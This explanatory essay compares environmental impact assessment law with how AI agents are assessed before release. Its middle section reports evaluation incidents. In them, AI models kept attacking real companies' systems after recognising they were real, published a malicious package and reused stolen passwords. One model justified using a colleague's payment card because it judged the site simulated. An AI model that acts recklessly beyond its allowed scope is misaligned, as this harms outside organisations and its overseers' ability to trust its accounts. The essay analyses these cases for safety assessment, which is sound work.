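# What environmental impact assessment can teach the assessment of AI agents before release

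## How environmental impact assessment works

Environmental impact assessment (EIA) is the study of a proposed project's likely effects on the environment before a public authority approves it. Governments require it for roads, dams, mines, power lines and similar works. The United States introduced the requirement with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), and most other countries have since adopted similar laws. A typical study describes the project and the place it would affect, predicts the harm, and compares other ways of meeting the same need. The authority then considers the study and decides whether the project may go ahead.

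Companies face a comparable decision when they release an AI agent, which is an AI system that acts with limited supervision, for example by sending email or buying goods. Some effects appear only after release, once the agent is working for many people. Environmental law has dealt with decisions of this kind for more than fifty years.

### Why Congress passed NEPA

In the 1960s, federal agencies built or paid for much of what was changing the American landscape, and many had no legal duty to consider the environmental damage. Supporters of a national environmental policy argued that agencies were "neither able nor inclined" to consider it without one, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2011 history, *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*.

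Senator Henry Jackson's bill of 1969 at first did little more than authorise research and create an advisory council. At a hearing that April, the political scientist Lynton Caldwell urged him to make agencies include an evaluation of environmental effects in their proposals. Jackson agreed that a statement of policy was too weak and that departments needed an "action-forcing procedure". His amended bill required the responsible official to make a "finding" that the environmental impact had been studied. In December, House and Senate negotiators replaced the finding with a "detailed statement", and President Nixon signed the act on January 1, 1970.

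The new wording asked for much more. An official can make a finding in one sentence, while a detailed statement has contents that an outsider can check. The original text, which ACUS's *National Environmental Policy Act* reproduces in a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States, lists five:

- the environmental impact of the proposed action
- any harmful effects that the agency cannot avoid if it goes ahead
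- alternatives to the action
- the relationship between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity
- any irreversible commitment of resources.

The duty applies to "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". These actions include permits and grants, so a private or state project can come under NEPA when it needs federal approval or money. The official must consult other agencies and publish the statement with their comments.

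Congress gave no agency the power to enforce the National Environmental Policy Act. Citizens' groups began suing almost immediately, and judges worked out much of what the act required. The environmental impact statement became the centre of the law, but the Congressional Research Service found it unclear from the record whether Congress had intended that.

### A road through a wetland

Suppose a state transport department wants to build a nine-kilometre, two-lane road to take lorries out of a small town. The shortest route crosses a 200-hectare freshwater marsh. The department is the proponent, the party that wants approval. It hopes for federal highway money and needs a federal permit to fill part of the marsh. The example is invented, but most EIA systems would put such a road through the same stages.

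Environmental impact assessment starts with screening, the decision whether a project needs an assessment. NEPA applies to the road because it uses federal money and needs a federal permit. It would not apply if the state paid for the whole road and needed no federal permit. Repaving the old road through the town would probably count as routine work that needs no study, but building a new embankment across a marsh would not.

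In scoping, the agency decides which effects, places, periods and alternatives the study must cover. For example, it decides whether to include the river downstream as well as the marsh, and whether the houses that builders may put up beside a new junction count as an effect of the road. The alternatives might include a longer route around the marsh, a viaduct, a ban on heavy lorries in the town, and building no road. If the study excludes the river, it will find no harm there, so scoping can determine much of the result before anyone has measured anything.

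Ecologists then describe the baseline, the conditions against which they will measure the road's effects. They record water levels for a year and count 40 breeding pairs of a wading bird. But if the marsh is already drying out and would hold only 30 pairs in twenty years even without the road, comparing later counts with today's 40 would wrongly attribute the loss of ten pairs to the road.

The next step is to predict the project's effects. Engineers model the embankment and find that it would act as a low dam, lowering the water on one side by 20 centimetres in summer. Twelve pairs of birds nest on the ground that would dry out. The estimate that all twelve pairs would be lost assumes that the model represents the soil correctly and that the birds would disappear, although some might move elsewhere.

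The agency judges whether the loss of 12 pairs is significant, meaning serious enough to require full study, mitigation or refusal. It may call the loss minor if the species is common and a neighbouring marsh holds 3,000 pairs. That judgement would be harder to defend if this were one of the last three colonies in the region.

Mitigation is any measure meant to avoid, reduce or compensate for an effect. The department could move the route, put culverts under the embankment so that water passes through, or turn a drained field elsewhere back into marsh. If the culverts would save eight of the 12 pairs, the study can report a remaining loss of four, but that figure holds only as long as somebody keeps the culverts clear.

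At the decision stage, the agency weighs the study and the comments on it against the case for the road. It may approve the road, approve it with conditions, or refuse. Once the road is open, field staff monitor its effects by counting the birds and measuring the water, and compare the results with the prediction. If the marsh dries out despite the prediction, the conditions of approval may require the department to act.

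### Three levels of review in the United States

US agencies choose between three levels of review based on how significant they expect an action's effects to be, so not every action goes through all of those stages.

The lowest level is the categorical exclusion. An agency lists classes of action that normally have no significant effect, and an action on the list needs no further study unless the agency sees something unusual about the case. The *Regulatory Tracker* from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme gives routine maintenance as an example.

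If the agency expects no significant effect, or is unsure, it writes an environmental assessment. This shorter study ends either in a finding of no significant impact, which closes the review, or in a decision to prepare the full study, the environmental impact statement. Agencies can count mitigation towards the finding. If the culverts bring the loss down to four pairs, the road may never need a full statement, so the department has a strong reason to promise culverts.

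For a full environmental impact statement, the agency publishes a notice of intent and takes public comments, usually for 30 days. It ends the process with a record of decision that names the chosen alternative and any required mitigation. *NEPATEC v2.0* (Munikoti, Nally and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps as background to a collection of more than 120,000 NEPA documents. It also reports that final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages in a government sample.

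| Level | When an agency uses it | Limits under the 2023 amendments | Estimated share of reviews, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The action belongs to a class that normally has no significant effect | No page limit; usually takes days or weeks | About 95% |
| Environmental assessment | Significant effects are unlikely, or their significance is unknown | 75 pages, one year | Under 5% |
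| Environmental impact statement | The agency can reasonably foresee significant effects | 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects; two years | Under 1% |

The page limits leave out citations and appendices, and agencies may extend the deadlines.

The shares in the table are rough estimates from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that NEPA created. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported them in *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014). GAO found that most agencies did not count their exclusions or shorter assessments, so nobody could check the estimates against a government-wide total.

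Better data now exist for energy. In *NEPA by the Numbers*, Zapatka and Landau (2026) examined about 32,000 energy-related reviews, most of them since 2000, and found that 91% were categorical exclusions. The share was 96% at the Department of Energy and 87% at the Bureau of Land Management, the two agencies with the most complete records. These percentages count a minor repair and a pipeline across several states as one review each. Zapatka and Landau point out that a few major projects can have an outsized impact, and that heavy use of exclusions is a success only if agencies apply them to the right actions.

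Even so, most actions fall under the lowest level of review. More than 100,000 federal actions a year are subject to NEPA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). If nine in ten are exclusions, about 90,000 decisions a year rest on an agency's earlier judgement about a whole class of actions.

The proponent may write the assessment or the full statement, but the lead federal agency remains responsible for the contents, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) explains. The agency also decides whether to approve the project. When it proposes a project itself, such as a timber sale in a national forest, the same agency writes the assessment and makes that decision.

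### The European directive

The European Union has required assessments since 1985. The current law is Directive 2011/92/EU, as amended by Directive 2014/52/EU. Each member state implements it through its own planning and permit laws.

Most screening under the directive relies on two lists. Projects in Annex I, such as motorways, oil refineries and nuclear power stations, always need an assessment. For projects in Annex II, the national authority decides whether one is needed, either case by case or by using thresholds such as length or area. A new road with four or more lanes falls under Annex I if it is at least 10 kilometres long. The invented road has two lanes, so it falls under Annex II. The authority would have to consider the road's location, and the directive specifically mentions wetlands. The authority normally has 90 days to decide and must publish its reasons. Europe has no equivalent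 of the American environmental assessment, so after screening a project either goes through the full procedure or leaves the process.

If the road needs an assessment, the developer writes the report and must use competent experts. The authority must have, or be able to call on, enough expertise to examine the report. The public gets at least 30 days to comment. The authority then reaches a reasoned conclusion about the significant effects and decides whether to grant consent. Since the 2014 amendments, if it approves a project with significant adverse effects, it must also attach monitoring measures where appropriate.

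Under European law, the developer writes the environmental impact report and the authority assesses it. If the developer is also the authority, for instance when a city builds its own tramway, the directive requires it to separate the conflicting functions within its organisation.

### What the procedure does not forbid

An agency can comply fully with NEPA and still approve a project that does great harm. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The US Forest Service had issued a permit for a ski resort on national forest land in Washington State. Its environmental impact statement contained only a conceptual mitigation plan. Much of the expected damage would come from building outside the forest, and for that the plan mostly suggested steps that state and local governments might take, according to the summary in *Case Law Details*. Opponents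 argued that the Forest Service owed the public a finished plan and a worst-case analysis.

The Court rejected both demands. A statement must discuss mitigation in reasonable detail so that the agency and the public can judge how bad the effects will be, but NEPA does not require the agency to adopt or carry out a mitigation plan. The Court wrote that the act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". It added that the Forest Service could lawfully have allowed the skiing even if the whole local mule deer herd was lost, provided that it had followed the procedure. The EU's Court of Justice read the European directive similarly in *Leth v Austria* (2013), holding that it does not prohibit projects that harm the environment.

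The agency in charge of the invented road could therefore approve it even if all 40 pairs of birds would be lost, as long as it had an honest impact statement that included this loss. Other laws may still stop the road. For example, filling the marsh requires a permit under the Clean Water Act, which has its own conditions. Agencies often use the NEPA process to organise the studies these laws require.

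Requiring an environmental assessment can change projects even if the requirement doesn't prohibit any, because officials have to consider alternatives and opponents learn about projects in advance. Evidence for this is thin. GAO found that information on the benefits of NEPA reviews was largely qualitative, although officials and earlier studies credited the reviews with exposing design problems that would have cost more to fix later.

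### US law in December 2026

Three changes since 2023 have altered much of the American system.

The first came in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, which wrote the page limits and deadlines into NEPA. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 (FRA)*, the act also let agencies use one another's categorical exclusions and required them to set up procedures for proponents to prepare studies under agency supervision.

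The second was the end of the government-wide regulations. Since 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality had issued rules that agencies and courts treated as binding. In November 2024 a federal appeals court declared that the Council had never had the power to issue binding rules (Congressional Research Service, *Marin Audubon Society v. Federal Aviation Administration*, 2025). President Trump's Executive Order 14154 then revoked the 1977 order on which the rules rested, and in February 2025 the Council withdrew them, effective that April (*Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, 2025). A final rule in January 2026 confirmed the withdrawal unchanged and left each agency's own procedures as the main working rules, as the law firm Pillsbury noted. One result is that agencies no longer have a general duty to publish a draft statement for comment. In May 2025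 the Supreme Court also told judges to defer more to agencies' choices about which effects to study (*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*).

The third change came on December 3, 2026, when President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, the 2026 permitting act, as the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026) confirms. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) called it the biggest overhaul of energy and infrastructure permitting in decades. The bill as introduced would have written into NEPA the rule from *Robertson* that NEPA mandates no particular outcome, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). It would also have let agencies combine categorical exclusions and accept equivalent state or tribal reviews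 in place of their own. The signed act sets a new test for which effects count, and it limits both lawsuits and later changes to permits.

The act's supporters want "faster permits, lower costs and more American jobs", in the words of the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). Critics want to keep the protections they believe the act removes. A letter from scholars of environmental law, *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), warned senators that it would make it easier to destroy wetlands and harder to stop their destruction in court. Agencies have until June 1, 2027, to rewrite their procedures, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026).

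## The side effects of AI agents and what is assessed before release

The hypothetical road would dry out part of a marsh, although the transport department does not want this. AI researchers call this kind of consequence a side effect, meaning something an agent's action causes that was not part of its task.

### What counts as a side effect

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot might also damage the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can list every such accident in advance.

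The robot learns by trying to increase a score that the designer calculates from an objective function. If the function covers only the box, nothing else in the room affects the score, so the robot may cause a lot of damage for a tiny gain in speed. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be harmful on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses penalising a robot for changing its surroundings. The designer could subtract points in proportion to *d(sᵢ, s₀)*, the distance between the present state of the room, *sᵢ*, and its state at the start, *s₀*. But this would also give the robot a reason to stop other people from changing anything. A better version compares the future with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. Ecologists make the same correction when they allow for a marsh that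 is already drying out. But doing nothing can also cause harm, for example when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. The penalty also depends on how change is measured, because a spinning fan can count as a constant state or as constant change.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* offered its approaches to avoiding side effects as preliminary ideas. A later survey, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), noted that an agent can avoid harmful side effects only if it understands the value of everything around it, including things its reward leaves out.

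Users instruct today's agents in ordinary language, and the underlying models contain far more information about what people would mind than a cleaning robot does. But the instructions are still incomplete. Someone who asks an agent to book a restaurant table for Friday doesn't add that it should not cancel that day's dentist appointment to make room in the calendar.

An agent can cause harm by failing at its task or through side effects, and the two need separate treatment. Suppose a user asks for running shoes in size 42. If the agent orders size 40, it has failed at the task. If it orders the right shoes but gets a discount by emailing an advertisement to everyone in the user's address book, the emails are a side effect. A test that checks only whether the right shoes arrived would count the second case as a success.

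Misuse is harm that the user intends. If a user tells an agent to open fifty false accounts to claim a new-customer discount fifty times, the agent is doing its task when it opens them. Developers try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse and by blocking users' accounts, but neither measure helps much against harm that results from an innocent request.

The definition also excludes the electricity and water that data centres consume. This consumption can be large, but it comes from running the computers, regardless of what the agent does with a user's money or email. An environmental study of the data centre is the natural place to assess it.

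Some side effects are welcome. An agent looking for a cheaper phone contract might discover that the user has been paying twice for insurance. Amodei and colleagues saw no need to prevent side effects that everyone likes. They treated avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. An assessment therefore has to consider people who never agreed to use the agent.

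### Four incidents during safety tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed four incidents in which its models entered the computer systems of real organisations during tests. Anthropic had begun searching its records after OpenAI reported that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

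All four incidents happened in tests of hacking ability that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of secret information on another machine. Anthropic's instructions put no limit on where the model could search and stated that it had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, and says that neither company knew about the connection.

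Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It attacked that company in four runs and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it recognized in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it did not stop. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system. It stopped after working out that the company had no connection with the exercise. In the last incident Anthropic found, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

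Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public repository for the fictional company's computers to install. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company outside the scenario, and the model then used that company's passwords to enter more of its systems.

The harm to the security company is a clear side effect, since the model had not set out to attack it and had no information that it existed. The Opus 4.7 incident is harder to classify because the model was attempting its task against the wrong target, so the attack was both a failure at the task and a harm to an outsider.

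Anthropic told the affected organisations on July 27. The two it could reach by the end of the month had not noticed anything. If the company had waited for complaints, it might never have learned of the damage.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as mainly an operational failure, saying the models had attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of a simulation, as their instructions suggested. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own accounts. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model still continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had explained away inconvenient evidence, which it called "biased reasoning", and had pursued the task despite possible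 harm, which it called "recklessness". The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real and had no solution within its proper limits. When its researchers built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. In environmental assessment, leaving these conditions out of the earlier tests would be a failure of scoping.

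Anthropic also had an alternative to the version of Mythos 5 it released. The alternative was trained with exercises meant to teach the model to respect limits, and the released version was trained without them. The released version scored slightly worse on safety tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers removing the exercises a mistake.

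The four incidents are weak evidence about everyday use because the models had been told to attack something and Anthropic had switched off safeguards that it ships with its products. Anthropic says one of those safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it has studied in depth. It has also given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to investigate all four.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5, which had no payment card of its own, used a colleague's in a simulated ticket purchase during training. Its reasoning included the concern that this might be financial misuse, but the model went ahead because the website was a simulation. It justified reckless, dishonest or destructive acts in this way in about 1 in 4,000 training episodes. Many of these episodes were faulty exercises with no proper solution, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in real purchases.

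### The scale of consumer agents

Agents that can spend their users' money are already mass-market products. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a personal agent for the general public on September 8. Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week, according to The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which drew on internal company data from some weeks after the launch.

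Shopping is a large part of the business. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that demand was so high that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had to get the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits. Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. It would then earn more when its agent buys more, so it has a financial interest in how cautious the agent is.

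OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through a user's connected accounts. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, having previously required a $100 plan, and began offering them in Europe. Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keep working after the user closes the conversation. They ask for approval before sensitive actions, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). In environmental assessment terms, these requests are mitigation. They work only if the software identifies the action as sensitive and the user reads the request before agreeing.

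The invented shopping agent is of similar size. It buys goods, sends email and makes bookings for 10 million users, each of whom accounts for an average of 20 actions a week. One action in 100,000 is unwanted, meaning that nobody asked for it and somebody would object to it. One in 100 of those unwanted acts is also costly and irreversible. These rates are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

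- 10 million users × 20 actions = 200 million actions a week
- 200 million ÷ 100,000 = 2,000 unwanted acts a week
- 2,000 ÷ 100 = 20 costly and irreversible acts a week.

Most of the 2,000 side effects are small. For example, the agent accepts a free trial that turns into a paid subscription, and the user gets a refund by phone. The 20 serious ones might include a non-refundable flight that the agent bought only to hold a price, or an email that reveals a user's illness to an employer.

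A person who used the agent for 20 actions a week would see one unwanted act about every 96 years, on average. Across all its users, the company would cause 104,000 unwanted acts a year, of which 1,040 would be costly and irreversible.

These numbers also make testing difficult. If each action independently has a probability *p* of being unwanted, the chance of seeing no unwanted actions in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A test of 10,000 actions would find no unwanted actions about 90% of the time. The developer would need to test about 300,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one unwanted action, and about 30 million for the same chance of seeing a costly and irreversible one. The test tasks would also have to resemble real ones, and somebody would have to notice the harm. If an agent reserves tables at four restaurants so that the user can choose later, and never cancels the other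 three, those restaurants lose money, but the user is satisfied and may not notice.

### Who must assess what

The duties fall on developers, which build AI models, and deployers, which put them to use. Meta and OpenAI do both, but a retailer could build a shopping agent on a model it rents from another company.

Large developers usually publish a system card when they release an important model, describing its abilities, the results of safety tests and the protective measures. Some also publish risk reports, in which they argue how likely their models are to cause serious harm. The developer decides most of what goes into these documents. Anthropic's earlier system cards had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness, so the company knew of these tendencies before the incidents, but not how severe the consequences could be.

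California made part of this practice compulsory in January 2026, when its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. Developers of the most computationally demanding models who have more than $500 million in annual revenue must assess catastrophic risks and publish a summary by the time they release a new model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

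The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic" risks, meaning those large enough to affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter must always examine four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks and send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office. Commitment 8 of the code, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses, also requires them to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each risk, and to give those people enough staff, money and information.

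For deployers, the AI Act works more like the European directive on environmental assessment and starts from a list of uses. *Article 27* of the act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of certain systems that the act classes as high-risk. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page gives education, healthcare and housing as examples of public services. A deployer has to describe:

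- how it will use the system
- for how long and how often it will use it
- which people and groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer must send the results to the national authority that supervises the market, and must update the assessment if it thinks any of these points has changed. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the developer.

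No deployer has to do this yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026 (IAPP, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), but the EU postponed them, and the duty now starts on December 2, 2027 (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The Commission published a draft questionnaire in November 2026 and is taking comments until January 15, 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version. Researchers already have a method, including a way to grade severity, in Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), which is not official EU guidance.

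Canada's government introduced its Algorithmic Impact Assessment in 2019, after scholars had proposed such assessments, partly on the model of environmental law. Federal departments, but not private companies, must complete a questionnaire before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions, and they must publish the results. The questions cover rights, health, economic interests and the environment. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, with stricter safeguards at the higher levels.

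ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, guides organisations in assessing an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and society. It covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and recommends reassessment as the system changes. Following it is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it.

The table compares how these instruments treat three kinds of harm that environmental studies have to consider. Harm to non-users includes the restaurants' lost bookings. An indirect effect happens later, farther away or through other people's actions, as when restaurants demand deposits from everyone because of the lost bookings. A cumulative effect is the combined result of several activities, such as agents from five companies making spare reservations.

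| Instrument | Who assesses, and when | Harm to non-users | Indirect effects | Cumulative effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards and risk reports | Developer, usually at release or at intervals | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers, by release | Yes, if catastrophic | Only if they contribute to a catastrophe | No; the harm must come from a single incident |
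| EU code of practice | Developers who signed, before release | Yes, if systemic | Yes, if systemic | Partly; it considers chain reactions, but one model at a time |
| Article 27 of the EU AI Act | Certain deployers, before first use, from December 2027 | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments, before use | Yes | No separate treatment | No; one system at a time |
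| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation, voluntarily | Yes | Organisation decides | Organisation decides |

A company could release the shopping agent under these rules without estimating its 2,000 unwanted acts a week. California's law and the European code might apply to the model inside it, but they focus on disasters. If each of the 20 serious acts a week cost somebody $5,000, the total would be $5.2 million a year spread over about a thousand events, while California's threshold is $1 billion in one incident. Shopping is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so Article 27 would not apply. In Europe the company would probably need a data protection impact assessment, because the agent reads the email and payment records of millions of people. That assessment would cover the message that revealed a user's illness, but not the restaurants' empty tables.

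## Deciding which effects are significant

A marsh would lose 12 pairs of birds to the invented road, and the shopping agent would commit 2,000 unwanted acts a week. Somebody has to decide whether those effects matter. *The significance spectrum and EIA significance determinations* (Ehrlich and Ross, 2015) documents specialists' complaints, dating back to at least 1983, that nobody has clearly explained how to do this. It is difficult partly because people use "significant" to answer three different questions.

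### Studying, measuring and accepting an effect

Under NEPA, an agency that expects a project to have a significant environmental effect must write a full study called an environmental impact statement. It may then approve the project anyway.

Within a study, "significant" describes how serious an effect is. In the road's impact statement, the loss of 12 pairs might count as significant because it is 30% of the colony.

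When the authority decides on the project, it has to judge whether the effect is acceptable. A serious loss may be worth accepting if the project would reduce the number of people killed by lorries in the town. Canada's 2012 assessment act, since replaced, tied the word "significant" closely to this decision by sending projects likely to cause significant adverse effects to the federal cabinet.

Ehrlich and Ross draw on Canadian cases and treat significance as a question of acceptability. A biologist can predict how many birds will disappear, but whether the public should accept the loss is not strictly a scientific question. In their method, the decision-maker sets a threshold for each thing that people value, weighs the evidence, and decides whether the effect crosses the threshold. If the effect is unacceptable, the decision-maker considers whether mitigation could make it acceptable.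 Ehrlich and Ross compare this decision to a judge's verdict, which is subjective but must rest on evidence and reasons.

Confusing the three questions can hide an effect. Suppose the shopping agent's developer decides that 20 costly and irreversible acts a week are acceptable given 200 million actions, most of them useful. That may be a reasonable decision about release, but it doesn't justify labeling the acts "not significant" and leaving them out of the study. Customers, banks and regulators might weigh the acts differently, but they can't if the developer never reports them.

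### Context and intensity

From 1978, regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality told US agencies to judge significance by context and intensity. FDA's *Appendix E of Preparing a Claim of Categorical Exclusion* (2006), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, reprints the definition in full. Context means the setting: the locality, the region, the interests affected and society as a whole. Intensity means the severity of the effect, and agencies had to consider ten points:

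- harmful effects, even where the agency believes the benefits outweigh them
- public health or safety
- unique features of the area, such as wetlands or parks
- how controversial the effects are likely to be
- how uncertain the effects are, and whether they involve unknown risks
- whether the action could set a precedent for later actions with significant effects
- whether the action belongs to a group with significant combined effects
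- damage to historic places or to scientific and cultural resources
- harm to endangered species or their critical habitat
- possible violations of environmental law.

The definition contained no numbers or weights, so a finding of significance depended heavily on the context an agency chose. The road would remove 30% of the pairs in its own marsh (12 of 40), but only 0.4% if the neighbouring marsh's 3,000 pairs were also counted. Under the regulations, the significance of a project on a single site would usually depend on its local effects.

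A federal appeals court focused on local effects in *Anderson v. Evans* (2002). The government had approved a plan for the Makah Tribe in Washington State to hunt up to five grey whales a year, and expected no significant effect on a population of many thousands. The court ordered a full environmental impact statement because hunters might take whales from the small group that returns to local waters each summer, and nobody knew how that would affect the group. The judges were also concerned that other countries might use the approval as a precedent to claim exceptions from whaling limits.

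Controversy referred only to disputes about a project's environmental effects, "not mere unpopularity", as NPI, an American training institute for heritage managers, explains. A petition with 50,000 signatures against the road would not count, but a disagreement between hydrologists about how far the water would fall might. In *National Parks Conservation Association v. Semonite* (2019), the Army Corps of Engineers had found that a power line on 17 towers across the James River, near the historic settlement of Jamestown, would have no significant impact. The National Park Service and other expert bodies repeatedly objected to the Corps' methods. A federal appeals court held that their objections made the effects controversial enough to require a full statement, but by then the line was already carrying electricity.

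The 1978 regulations treated uncertainty about a project's effects as a reason to study it more closely. Without a similar rule for AI agents, a developer that has done little testing could present its lack of evidence of harm as a sign that its agent is safe.

### What US agencies use now

The Council replaced this definition in 2020, restored context and intensity in 2024 with a revised list that left out controversy and precedent, and withdrew all its regulations in 2025. Agencies now work from the statute and their own procedures. *Legal and Ethics of Tech*, slides from the National Association of Environmental Professionals, quotes the 2023 amendments to the statute, which require a full statement for a "reasonably foreseeable significant effect" but don't define "significant".

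Several departments have moved most of their procedures out of binding regulations and into handbooks or guidance. The Council's template for these procedures suggests that agencies consider a non-binding monetary threshold, which could be based on a project's cost or its wider economic impact, above which they would treat an action as "major". Cost is easy to check but a poor guide to harm, since a cheap embankment can dry out a marsh while an expensive office block on an old car park may do little damage.

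Courts now also give agencies more freedom. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court told judges to accept an agency's choices that fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Opponents of a project like the James River power line would probably find it harder to win today.

Some reformers want to replace judgement with statistics. In *Redesigning NEPA Regulation to Unleash American Energy*, Hochman argues that the context-and-intensity test encouraged speculation about indirect and cumulative effects. He proposes a categorical exclusion for any class of action in which more than about 70% of similar past projects ended in a finding of no significant impact. He would keep a check for unusual cases.

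Hochman's rule would be easy to apply but very permissive. By his figures, 95–99% of environmental assessments end in a finding of no significant impact, so almost every class of action now assessed this way would qualify for an exclusion. The rule would also allow an exclusion for a class in which nearly three projects in ten had significant effects. And some past projects received that finding only because the proponent promised mitigation, which later projects might omit if nobody assessed them.

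### Europe's criteria and California's fair argument

European authorities combine lists with judgement. Annex I of the directive on environmental assessment settles the largest cases by type and size. For projects in Annex II, such as the two-lane road, the authority applies the criteria in Annex III, which fall into three groups:

- the project itself, including its size, waste, pollution and accident risk
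- its location, including how well the surroundings can absorb damage
- the possible effects, including their extent, probability, duration and reversibility.

Member states may set thresholds for Annex II projects, but they cannot base them on size alone. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Irish thresholds for projects such as peat extraction and forestry because they were based only on area. A small project can do serious harm in a sensitive place, and Ireland's rules let such projects avoid assessment.

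California's own law, the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, covers projects that state or local bodies carry out or approve. Under the Act, public agencies may publish numerical thresholds, and an effect above a threshold normally counts as significant. The air quality district for greater Los Angeles, for example, has used thresholds of 55 pounds of nitrogen oxides a day from a project in operation and an added cancer risk of 10 in a million.

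A project below the threshold may still need a full report. In *No Oil, Inc. v. City of Los Angeles* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that an agency must prepare one whenever substantial evidence supports a "fair argument" that the project may have a significant effect. Substantial evidence includes facts and expert opinion based on facts, but not speculation. The agency can't avoid the report by pointing to stronger evidence on the other side, because the purpose of the report is to resolve the disagreement.

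| System | What triggers a full study | Role of numbers | If qualified experts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| US regulations of 1978 | Significant effects, judged by context and intensity | None in the definition | The dispute counts towards a full study |
| US since 2025 | A reasonably foreseeable significant effect | Each agency decides | The agency decides, and courts defer to it |
| EU directive | Annex I, or a decision under Annex III | Size thresholds, which may not ignore location | The authority decides and gives reasons |
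| California | A fair argument that a significant effect may occur | Thresholds guide the decision but do not settle it | Substantial evidence on one side is enough |

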